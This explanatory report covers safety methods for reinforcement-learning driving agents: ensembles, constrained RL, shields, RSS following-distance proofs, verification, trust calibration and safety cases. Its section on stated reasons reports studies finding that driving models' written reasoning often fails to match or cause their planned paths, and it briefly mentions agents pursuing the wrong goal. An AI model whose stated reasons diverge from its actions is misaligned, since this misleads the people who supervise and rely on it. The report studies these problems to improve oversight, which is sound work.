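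An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. The CoinRun agents ran to the right regardless of their training seed, so an ensemble of them would agree while pursuing the wrong goal. Networks trained on the same reward function will also tend to share its omissions. If the reward function does not penalise driving against traffic, ten networks may all assign it similarly high values.

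The agent may not receive the information that would reveal a problem. Hoel and colleagues gave their agents the exact positions and speeds of visible vehicles. If a real car's cameras miss a pedestrian, the list of road users given to the agent describes an ordinary empty road, and nothing in that list would make the ten decision-making networks disagree. A monitor for the cameras would have to catch the error before the list reaches the agent.

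Engineers can check a car's self-assessment against what happens. If the car forecasts a 99% chance of success for each of 1,000 crossings, about ten should fail. If 40 fail, the forecasts are overconfident, and engineers can correct them without knowing the cause. This works well for frequent failures, such as crossings that take too long. But checking a forecast of one crash per million trips takes as many trips as measuring the crash rate directly.

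Surprising observations can also reveal a false model, as in Conlon and colleagues' method. The lorry could measure the approaching car's speed, find it improbable and make a new forecast, but it would still need time to act on the result. At 25 m/s on the highway, braking at 4 m/s², the lorry needed 25²/(2 × 4), or about 78 metres, to stop. The 200-metre sensor range left plenty of room, but if fog had cut the range to 70 metres, the warning would have come too late.

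Stopping is sometimes the wrong response. Hoel and colleagues allowed their lorry to stop only before the intersection, because a lorry stopped in the middle could cause more collisions. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. The response to a warning must therefore be safe in the situation that triggered it, which is hard to arrange when nobody foresaw that situation.

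These objections matter less when there is time to decide. If a forecast before departure shows that a route may flood, the company can keep the car at the depot, and it loses only a fare if the forecast is wrong. Engineers can also use warnings to choose new training situations, which Hoel and colleagues suggest may matter more than using them to trigger the brakes. If a fleet flags 1,000 moments and only ten involve real gaps in competence, reviewing all 1,000 may still be much quicker than searching every mile for those ten.

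Hoel (2021), in *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that a separate safety layer always monitors the agent's decisions, so decisions on the road do not rely on the agent's self-assessment alone. Hoel leaves open whether a learning-based method can guarantee safety.

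## Can safe behaviour be guaranteed whatever the agent has learned?

A speed limiter on a lorry works no matter who is driving. Some engineers want to limit what a driving agent can make the car do in a similar way, so that people can rely on the limits without finding out everything the agent's policy has learned. A limit that holds for every possible policy also holds for one with a hidden weakness or a wrong goal, and it still holds after retraining.

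Engineers have three main ways to limit an agent's behaviour, whatever it has learned. Constrained RL limits the average amount of unsafe behaviour. A shield checks each action before the car carries it out. Formal verification, the strongest of the three, proves mathematically that a policy or a whole vehicle can't break a rule.

### Limiting the average cost

Constrained RL takes safety out of the reward function and gives it a separate score, the cost. The agent has to collect as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays within a budget B:

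maximise E[Σ rₜ] while E[Σ cₜ] ≤ B

In a common version, training subtracts w × cost from the reward, raising the weight w while the average cost is above a set limit and lowering it while the average is below. Designers therefore state how much cost they will accept instead of guessing how many points a collision should lose. Outsiders can question that limit more easily than they could a penalty.

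The budget applies only to an average. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery vehicle that must not spend more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its load. Suppose a policy spends 40 steps there on half of its trips and none on the others. Its average is 20, so it meets a budget of 20 but breaks the requirement on half of its trips.

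A limit of one collision per 10,000 trips still permits that collision, and it permits an agent whose collisions all happen in one kind of situation. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that a limit on expected cost does not make each action safe. The average collision rate may also rise in traffic unlike the training traffic. In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), an agent with a safety constraint still collided in 6.0% of its last 200 training episodes, though it might collide less after training because agents often experiment while they train.

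### Checking every action

A shield checks each action the policy proposes against a safety rule and replaces any action that fails. For a small task, a program can build the shield automatically. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in simple grid worlds where the agent must keep out of lava. Engineers supply the rule and a model of the world. The program calculates the probability that each action in each state will lead to a violation, then blocks every action whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.001. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava.

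This calculation takes much longer as the driving task gets more complex. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that keeps a car 20 m from others on a simulated highway. It took 0.1 seconds to compute for two lanes and a fixed speed, and 50 seconds for three lanes and a variable speed. Real roads have far more possible states, so engineers often use a formula instead.

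### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a widely used set of such formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into conditions that a computer can check. For two cars driving the same way in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

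d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. The terms are:

- v and v_f: the speeds of the following car and the car in front
- ρ: the following car's response time
- a: the most that the following car might accelerate during that time
- b: the braking that the following car will at least achieve afterwards
- b_f: the hardest braking expected of the car in front

The first two terms of the formula give the distance the following car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

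Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the following car might accelerate at 2 m/s² and will then brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The safe gap is

7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 m

Whenever the gap becomes smaller than the formula requires, the following car must start braking within half a second and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front. When the gap becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room to stop. Braking ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, so the same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that this following rule prevents collisions. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy does while the gap is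 safe.

The guarantee depends on the braking rates it assumes. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 28.5 m. A car that kept only 25.7 m would be 2.8 m short, and in the worst case would hit the front car at about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h). The following car's brakes matter even more. If wear reduced their braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe gap would grow from the original 25.7 m to 36.4 m.

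Designers could avoid guessing how hard the front car brakes by assuming it could stop instantly. This would raise the gap from 25.7 to 39.8 m at 15 m/s, and from 79 to 135 m at 30 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that traffic could not flow normally with such gaps, and they want regulators to choose reasonable values.

### The same policies with and without a shield

In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) tested ten RL policies in simulations of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, Germany. They deliberately chose policies from early in training, which drove fast and crashed often. In each run, one policy drove all the cars.

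One shield calculates ten times a second whether each car could still brake to a standstill along its route without touching another car or the edge of its lane. If a proposed action would make that impossible, the shield substitutes a similar action that keeps it possible. Xu and colleagues compared this shield with several other shields.

| | Collisions per km | Cars reaching their exit per second | Switches to the emergency stop per 1,000 decisions |
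|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1.39 | 0.87 | – |
| Shield that looks one step ahead | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Shield that answers every unsafe action with an emergency stop | 0 | 1.18 | 65.7 |
| Xu and colleagues' shield | 0 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

Progress improved because fewer cars crashed before reaching their exits. The shield changed 13.7% of the policies' actions at first, and 6.1% after Xu and colleagues trained the policies further with the shield on and a penalty for each correction. Even with the shield off, the retrained policies collided 0.04 times per km, 95% less often than before the extra training.

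The shield that looks one step ahead failed because it could allow an action that left no safe action for the next step. All of its collisions happened after it had done this. RSS and the shield by Xu and colleagues both prevent this by always keeping enough room to stop.

Finally, the team replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers at the roundabout with retrained, shielded policies. The policies had no collisions, but the recorded traffic covered only 115 km, which is weak evidence by itself. The main reason to expect no collisions is therefore the proof behind the shield, which assumes that every car cooperates and broadcasts its position, speed and route without delay. The simulations also left out pedestrians and cyclists.

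A shield with a cruder rule gives less protection. Tomashevskiy ran the same RL driver with and without a shield that limited how close the car came to other vehicles or the road's edge. Across four simulated tasks, the shield cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The remaining collisions happened when the shield had no acceptable alternative or when an action passed the test but still led to a crash.

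A shield must also be able to override the policy. In an example from *AutoAgent0* (2026), a monitor using RSS issued a braking request as animals crossed the road, but the driving software scored its original plan higher, and the car hit the animals.

### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification can examine the policy itself. Suppose a simple policy brakes whenever 0.2d − 3 is below zero, where d is the measured distance to an obstacle in metres. For any reading between 9 and 11 m, the result lies between −1.2 and −0.8, so the policy brakes for every reading in that range, even though nobody could test them all one by one.

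Verification programs follow ranges of values through the layers of a neural network, but the ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose two units always have equal outputs between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that treats the two outputs separately gets a range from −1 to 1, which may be too wide to prove anything. The program can split the inputs into smaller ranges and try again, but in the worst case the number of ranges grows exponentially.

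Such a proof covers one decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes it from a proof about the whole control loop, in which the policy's actions affect the situations it meets next. To check the whole loop, a program starts from a set of possible situations, calculates every situation that could follow at each step, and checks that none is a collision. This requires a model of how the car and everyone around it can move. The calculated ranges of possible situations also widen from step to step.

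Proofs of this second kind have no standard benchmarks, so it is hard to say which is the largest learned controller verified so far, but published results are still far from the scale of a driving model. The benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues report mostly concern single decisions and use simple networks for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart or keeping aircraft apart. On one aircraft task, finding every input that led to an unsafe action took an hour and three quarters, while an approximate method found about 91% of them in 13 seconds.

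*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method for training a controller together with a proof of its safety. The method outperformed earlier ones but worked only for systems with up to five dimensions. A single car's position, heading, speed and steering angle already make up five dimensions. The driving model that Shi and colleagues post-trained has about a billion weights and receives camera images. Many driving models also use transformers, and Marzari and colleagues list verifying transformers as an open problem.

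Verifying the shield is currently much more practical than verifying the learned policy. The following-distance rule fits on one line, and its proof holds for a policy of any size. Waymo's onboard validation layer also checks proposed paths, though Waymo has not published a proof of what the layer guarantees.

### What the guarantees leave out

A shield can only check the situation as the car perceives it. If the sensors show the car in front as 30 m away when it is 24 m away, a shield that requires 25.7 m will let the policy speed up. Much of the research avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues' cars share their exact positions, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) takes the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator.

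The shield's model of its own car can be wrong too. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, added shields to cruise-control policies, most of them trained by RL. In some of the 2,400 simulated drives, the car was heavier than usual, was climbing a slope or responded more weakly to commands. A shield with a single model of the car kept the required safe gap throughout 74.4% of the drives. One that allowed for eight combinations of weight, slope and response did so in 99.0%. There were no collisions with either shield. Engineers therefore have to check that the shield's model still matches the car after any change to it.

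Other road users may break the assumptions by braking harder than expected or swerving into the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with traffic on every side can't rule out a collision. RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause one. Passengers may want a stronger guarantee, since collisions caused by others can injure them too.

Some rules are missing from shields because nobody has included them. At the Aachen roundabout, human drivers usually gave way unless the approaching car was at least 3.9 seconds away. The shielded policies usually went first if the approaching car was more than 1.4 seconds away, even when it had to brake. The shield allowed this because it contained no rule about right of way. That rule could be added, but others are hard to write down. For example, the law asks drivers to take "reasonable care", and what counts as reasonable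 changes with social norms and court decisions.

A rule can also be easy to write but hard to apply. A shield can enforce "Do not enter a closed lane" only if the car recognises the closure, and in Phoenix Waymo's cars failed to recognise the signs. A shield with only the following-distance rule would let a car drive into roadworks as long as it kept a safe distance from the vehicle in front.

Strict rules can also make a car too cautious to be useful. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) tested a shield on cars trying to join a group of connected vehicles. In the heaviest traffic, 91.6% of attempts succeeded, 0.1% failed, and the cars gave up on the rest. Giving up is acceptable if a car can try again later, but a car that gives up at every busy junction blocks the road. Delayed observations add to the caution. In *Towards Responsible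 AI* (2025), a driving shield had to step in earlier as delays grew, because it always allowed for the worst that the other car might have done in the meantime.

Better information can reduce this caution. The safety layer in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) made fewer emergency stops when it could use lane positions from the car's learned software to identify obstacles outside the lane. But a safety layer that uses the learned software's output may also repeat its mistakes, so engineers have to limit what the layer accepts.

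### What remains to be tested

Defenders of these methods reply that a guarantee is useful even if its assumptions sometimes fail, because it reduces what testing has to show. If a proof rules out hitting the car in front whenever its assumptions hold, then

P(hitting the car in front) ≤ P(an assumption fails)

Engineers can often study the assumptions without letting the agent drive. For example, they can use recordings of ordinary traffic to measure how hard people brake, and those measurements remain valid after they retrain the agent.

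Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate how much testing RSS could save. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving, a thousand times fewer than with human drivers. Showing on the road that a car meets this target would take about a billion hours of driving after each change to the planning software. If RSS rules out dangerous planning, the main remaining task is to test the sensors, which they estimate would take around 100,000 hours of recorded data.

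This large saving requires sensor systems that fail independently. Suppose a car has two, and each misses an obstacle once in 31,600 hours. If the misses are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/r rule, showing that each system is this reliable takes about 95,000 hours of testing. But if one miss in 100 has a shared cause, such as thick fog, both fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times the target rate. A test of 100,000 hours would probably not include any such failure.

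A shield also gives engineers an early measure of how an update has changed the policy. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) uses the intervention rate, the share of decisions in which the shield overrides the policy. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so a rise in overrides from 6% to 14% would be obvious within a day's driving, whereas a rise in crashes might take months to detect. But overrides reveal only conflicts with the shield's rules, so engineers still have to test how the new policy handles school buses, police officers and anything else those rules don't cover.

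## What helps people trust an agent as much as it deserves?

Engineers can learn about an agent's competence from tests and proofs, but people who ride in or supervise the car seldom read either. They need something shorter, such as a list of the car's limits, a few clips of its driving or a message explaining why it is braking. This information helps if people then rely more on a good agent and less on a bad one, or if they step in when the agent is about to fail and otherwise leave it alone. Researchers who measure only whether trust went up can't tell whether people now trust the agent too much.

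*Information vs situation* (2025) is an online study in which 206 people with driving licences rated an imagined self-driving car that displayed either very little information or a full account of what it was detecting and planning. The amount of information affected their trust and comfort. But the car was equally competent in both versions, so the results can't show which group trusted it the right amount.

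### Telling people what the car can't do

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) varied the car's competence in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*. They recruited 56 people, and 48 finished. Each person sat in the passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car, holding an emergency-stop button, for a ten-minute drive with five hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction. One version of the car could handle only one hazard, and another could handle four. People earned points for letting the car drive, lost 200 for a needless stop and lost 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the drive.

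In the main groups, 21 people rode twice in the weak car and 12 rode twice in the strong one. Before the second ride, a researcher read out a plain explanation of the car's limits and the reasons for them. For example, a cheap camera sees poorly in rain and fog.

| Average per person | Weak car, before | Weak car, after | Strong car, before | Strong car, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (0–100) | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
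| Accidents | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Needless stops | 0.48 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 1.36 |

(With the strong car, the changes in accidents and needless stops were small enough to be chance.)

The researchers had told people that trusting a system meant believing that "it does what it says on the box", so someone who had just heard an honest account of a bad car could reasonably give it a high trust rating. The ratings therefore don't necessarily show poor calibration, even though people's trust in the weak car doubled when they learned about its defects, and the gap between the two cars shrank from 22 points to 5.

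The riders' use of the button is better evidence. All 21 had an accident in the weak car on the first drive, and only eight did on the second. Between them, they also made about 46 more needless stops on the second drive, or three to four for each accident avoided. Part of that increase arose because the first drives ended early in a crash, which left less time for needless stops. Practice may explain part of the drop in accidents, since everyone heard the explanation before the second drive. A control group of 15 heard no explanation and showed no significant change in trust, but they switched cars between drives, so their results don't show how much a second ride in the same car helps.

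Most of the accidents happened because people pressed the button too late rather than not at all. A rider who knows that a camera works poorly in rain can't tell from that alone which pedestrian it has missed. Khastgir and colleagues therefore suggest adding live information about the car's current and planned actions.

In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of live information, a message telling the person supervising the car to brake. Their 50 participants supervised a simulated Level 3 car, which drives itself but requires a person to take over when asked. On each of four drives, the car began to follow the vehicle in front too closely, and the message appeared on only two of them. In light traffic, participants rated their trust at 4.96 out of 7 after a drive with the message and 3.89 after one without. In heavy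 traffic, the ratings were 4.35 and 3.89.

The car made the same mistake every time, so its driving can't explain why people trusted it more when it warned them. Some of the extra trust was still deserved, because a car that warns of its failures is easier to supervise. How much depends on whether people braked sooner after a warning, but the published results cover only their ratings.

### Showing the moments that matter

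Engineers can write a list of a policy's limits only if they know them, and with a policy learned by RL they may not. Some researchers therefore let people watch the policy and judge for themselves. Nobody can watch everything, and most of a drive is uninformative, because on an empty road it hardly matters whether the car speeds up or slows down a little.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, pick out the moments when the choice does matter. They call a state critical if, by the agent's own estimates, acting at random would be much worse than acting well:

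max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The maximum and the average are over all available actions, and t is a threshold. Suppose that an agent can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. On an empty road, it estimates the returns at 9.8, 10.0 and 9.9, so the best action beats the average by only 0.1. When the car in front brakes hard, the estimates are 8, −3 and −5, so the best action beats the average of 0 by 8. With a threshold of 1, only the second state is critical.

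A person who looks through an agent's critical states may find that the agent chooses the wrong action in one of them, or that an important state is missing. If the list includes pedestrians on marked crossings but none anywhere else, a supervisor should be ready to take over when someone crosses between parked cars.

To test the idea, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. The policies had similar average crash rates, once every 700 time steps for the better one and once every 640 for the worse one. Many of the crashes were unavoidable because the policies could only steer. But the worse policy failed in some simple situations that the better one had learned to handle.

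Sixty people, recruited online, saw both policies in one of three forms: ten critical states, random states or a one-minute drive. They then looked at pictures of traffic and rated how likely they would be to take control. Those who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to say they would take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference. The critical-states group also reported more trust in the better policy, but that difference could have been chance.

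This is good evidence that people can tell two policies apart when their crash rates barely differ. It is weaker evidence that they know when to intervene, because nobody had to supervise a moving car, and the result combines seven scenes when the worse policy failed in only some of them. People who had seen critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy, including the worse one.

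In a second experiment, using the video game Pong, the researchers made up lists of critical states, each with at most one fault, and showed them to some of the 72 participants. A wrong action in a list lowered trust sharply, but a missing state had no significant effect on trust. People who saw a list with a missing state were perhaps slightly more inclined to take control.

This is a serious weakness for driving. If an agent has never learned that traffic cones matter, it will assign similar values to entering a closed lane and staying out of it. The closed lane will then never appear among its critical states, so a viewer will notice the gap only if they think of closed lanes on their own.

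### Summaries of a whole policy

HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, does something similar with video. It scores each state in recordings of the agent by how much depends on the action chosen there, then extracts short clips around the most important states. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes the result as a fixed number of clips, each a run of consecutive states and actions.

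Clips of an agent in its most important states have helped people understand what it can do, according to *I Don't Think So* (2021). But two agents that behave alike in those states can look alike even if one is much better overall. The paper therefore compares agents by showing situations where they choose different actions. This would suit software updates, since a reviewer could watch only the situations where a retrained driving policy acts differently from the old one.

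Viewers also have to guess how the car will behave in situations the clips don't show, and they do so in different ways. After watching a car give way to a bus, one person may expect it to do the same in any scene that looks similar, while another may infer the car's goal and predict its behaviour from that. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that people use different methods in different contexts, and that a summary can work better when its clips suit the method the viewer uses.

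Clips of one car at a time can also mislead because they don't show how the cars' actions depend on each other. When two cars approach a narrow bridge, for example, each may be most likely to go first, but they will never both do so. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found, in a study of 20 people, that participants answered questions about agents' joint behaviour better with a summary of how the agents coordinate than with separate diagrams of what each agent would most likely do.

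Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each moment in several ways, because an agent can be in trouble for different reasons. Their "interestingness" measures include:

- **Value:** how much return the agent expects from here on
- **Confidence:** how strongly the policy favours one action
- **Goal conduciveness:** how fast the expected return is rising or falling
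- **Incongruity:** how far the latest result differs from what the agent expected
- **Riskiness:** how much worse the wrong action would be than the right one

Confidence is 1 − 2J, where J is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities divided by its largest possible value. With two actions, a 50–50 split scores −1, a 90–10 split scores 0.06 and a 99–1 split scores 0.84. Incongruity is the same gap that drives learning in many RL algorithms:

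r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected return from state s. Suppose an agent moves from a state with a value of 5 to one with a value of 2 and receives no reward. Ignoring discounting, the incongruity is 0 + 2 − 5 = −3. Something has gone unexpectedly wrong, so an engineer may want to look at that moment.

The three researchers tried these measures on an agent that commands troops in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, but did not test whether they helped anyone. In an earlier study by Sequeira and Gervasio, people watched clips chosen by different measures. Some measures conveyed the agent's abilities and limits better than others, and using a variety of them helped people more. All the measures come from the agent's own estimates, so they can miss what the agent has not learned.

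### Confidence reports and the choice to delegate

An agent can estimate its own chance of success and report it before the task begins, so that people don't have to judge from examples. Israelsen and colleagues describe experiments in which people supervised a simplified version of their doughnut deliveries. One group received reports on both the likely outcome and the quality of the agent's plan. They completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, and said they trusted the agent only slightly more. The small rise is encouraging because the task was difficult for the agent, and a large rise would suggest that people were impressed merely by getting a report.

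Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, measured trust by how much control people gave a simulated robot. Online participants guided the robot across a grid and could switch at any time between steering it themselves and letting it navigate on its own. When the robot gave an assessment of its own ability before the start, people's trust matched its real ability more closely and the results improved. Again, the trust that people reported rose only a little.

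Whether someone hands over control also depends on their confidence in themselves. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found in non-driving experiments that people delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their own judgement. Each belief mattered even when the other stayed the same. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) asked people online whether they would hand control to a simulated drone. People's decisions depended on what they thought the drone could do and what they thought it was trying to do, as well as on their overall trust in it.

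An accurate confidence report can still lead to a bad decision if the driver misjudges her own ability. Suppose a car correctly reports a 1% chance of failing at an icy junction. The driver's own chance of failing is 2%, but she believes it is 0.5%, so she takes over and doubles the risk. A better estimate from the car would not help her, but an accurate record of her own driving might.

### Do the stated reasons explain the driving?

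Explanations of single decisions may also be wrong about why the agent acted. A saliency map, for example, colours the parts of an image that most affected an agent's output. If the map highlights a pedestrian as the car slows, the agent may still have been responding to the crossing underneath rather than to the pedestrian. One way to find out is to remove the pedestrian and see whether the car still slows.

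In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain RL agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They then showed how to test such explanations in Atari games by changing part of the game and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but don't establish them.

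Some recent driving models write out their reasons in ordinary language, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck", before they plan a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) checked whether the path depends on the words. They kept the camera images the same, edited the model's written reasoning and had the model plan again. Even a paraphrase can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted that effect. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

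| Model | Path change, reasoning deleted | Path change, decision rewritten | Path change, cameras blanked | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

(Path changes are averages over the whole planned path, in recorded real traffic.)

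Removing AutoVLA's reasoning moved its path more than changing the reasoning did, so the presence of text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to content more consistently than the other models, but even rewriting its stated decision moved its path only a fifth as far as removing the camera input did. According to Manalu and colleagues, the two Alpamayo models differ only in that Alpamayo-1.5 also had RL post-training. RL may therefore have strengthened the link between the reasoning and the path, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

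A safe car ought to ignore a sentence that contradicts its cameras, so a weak link between the sentence and the manoeuvre would be desirable. But a driver who reads the sentence as the cause of the manoeuvre would then be mistaken.

The last column of the table gives the results of a simpler test, whether the unedited text describes the path correctly. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path nearly always matched. For the two Alpamayo models, the path matched about half the time, no better than chance. The test may understate how often their text is right, because it considers only where the path ends. A car that moves right around a truck and then returns to its lane can count as a mismatch.

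AutoVLA therefore described its direction well, even though rewriting the description had little effect on the car's path. Both the description and the path probably follow from the same images and navigation instructions, so the description can still help people predict the path. But if the two no longer match in an unfamiliar situation, the description may sound just as plausible as before.

The researchers also edited the images to remove the object cited as the reason in a model's reasoning. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, which shows that the text does depend on the scene. But the planned path did not always change with the reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its planned path stayed almost the same.

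Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning barely changed the planning scores, but removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them a lot. They suspect the reasoning is a by-product of training and not a step towards the decision.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models more than 7,000 questions about what was influencing the car in recorded scenes. The best model got 70.6% right, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly were hardly more likely to plan accurate paths (the correlation between accuracy and path error was −0.1). With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible.

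Driving models also answered worse than the general models they were built from. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, 34 points below its base model. Chembu and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to the rewards used in post-training, though they counted unreadable answers as wrong, which may explain part of the loss. In one scene, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory versions, and its path did not change. The larger experiment by Manalu and colleagues, with 349 driving events, is better evidence, and it suggests that the reasoning has a modest effect on this model.

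### Trust that grows because nothing goes wrong

People who supervise a Level 2 system learn about it mainly from their own drives. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake on average once every 5,000 miles. After three months at 1,000 miles a month, 55% of drivers will not have seen one. Their trust will probably have grown, and some will have started to look away from the road.

Drivers who trust the software because of their own trips with it are relying on too little evidence. By the 3/r rule, showing that it crashes no more often than the human drivers in the IIHS study would take about 740,000 miles without a crash and without the driver stepping in, which is about 60 years of driving at 1,000 miles a month.

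Better software can make drivers supervise it less carefully, which can cancel the gain in safety. If a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and a wary driver catches 95% of them, one gets through every 20,000 miles. If engineers then make the software ten times as reliable, but the driver relaxes and catches only half of its mistakes, one still gets through every 20,000 miles.

Warnings help with mistakes that the system detects. When it misses one, the driver has to notice and correct it, after months of not having to intervene. Telling drivers the system's limits could help to some extent, as it did with the weak car in the simulator. But those participants used the information within minutes of hearing it, whereas a driver may have to remember the manual months after reading it.

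### Opinions about driverless cars in general

Trust can also fall for poor reasons. Correa-Jullian and colleagues asked their participants about automated driving before and after the four simulated drives.

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| I would feel safe in an automated vehicle | 74% | 28% |
| The system provides more safety than manual driving | 58% | 24% |

The participants were 50 volunteers aged 19 to 39, so the percentages don't describe the public. The size of the change is still striking. After about 20 minutes with a simulated car that the researchers had programmed to follow too closely, many people changed their minds about automated vehicles in general, even though the crash records of real cars hadn't changed.

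We can't call either the earlier or the later figure correct, because the statements don't specify which car or which roads. The crash evidence supports the second statement for Waymo's taxis on city streets, but there is no comparable evidence for their freeway driving or for Tesla's robotaxis. Someone with well-calibrated trust would not give the same answer for all three, but a survey about "self-driving cars" allows only one answer. It would be more useful to name the service and the conditions, and ask people to estimate how often its cars crash compared with human drivers.

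### Do explanations simply make people more trusting?

Sceptics of explanations can point to much of this evidence. An explanation doubled trust in a car that failed at four hazards out of five. Showing people a policy's critical states made them less inclined to take control, even from the worse policy. A model's written reasons can sound sensible while having little to do with the path it chooses. A company that wants customers to feel comfortable might therefore add explanations without improving its cars.

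Explanations don't always raise trust. *Information vs situation* summarises a 2020 study by Ha and colleagues in which, when people thought the situation was risky, the fullest explanations produced the lowest trust and no explanation produced the highest. It also describes a 2015 simulator study by Koo and colleagues of a car that braked automatically. Messages that gave only the action, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. Messages that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", led to better driving, and people preferred them. Giving both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings, so choosing messages by how much people liked them would have ruled out the safest version.

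In the cases where information improved people's judgement, it concerned the particular system in front of them, it included the system's weaknesses, and people had a decision to make with it, such as whether to press a button or hand over control. Reassurance meets none of these conditions. The written reasons that current driving models give only partly meet the first, because the text may not describe what the system is about to do.

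A developer can test whether a kind of explanation merely reassures people by using it for both a good policy and a deliberately flawed one. If people rely on both policies equally, the explanation hasn't helped them judge competence, however much they like it. The flawed policy should sometimes fail by omission, because people in the Pong experiment tended to miss that kind of fault.

Passengers in a driverless taxi can make little use of most of this information, because they have no controls and their main decision is whether to get in. A plain statement of where the service has a good record and where it doesn't would help them more. Critical states and clips of disagreements are better suited to engineers and regulators, who can spend days studying them and compare them with a list of known hazards to find any that are missing, such as a closed lane.

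## What must be shown before release, and who decides?

Passengers can't test a driverless taxi before they get in, so they rely on someone else's decision to release it. Developers increasingly justify that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In some places a regulator reviews the safety case, but elsewhere only the developer assesses it.

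### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car waits for a stopped school bus until the bus is ready to leave". Evidence is anything that establishes relevant facts, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

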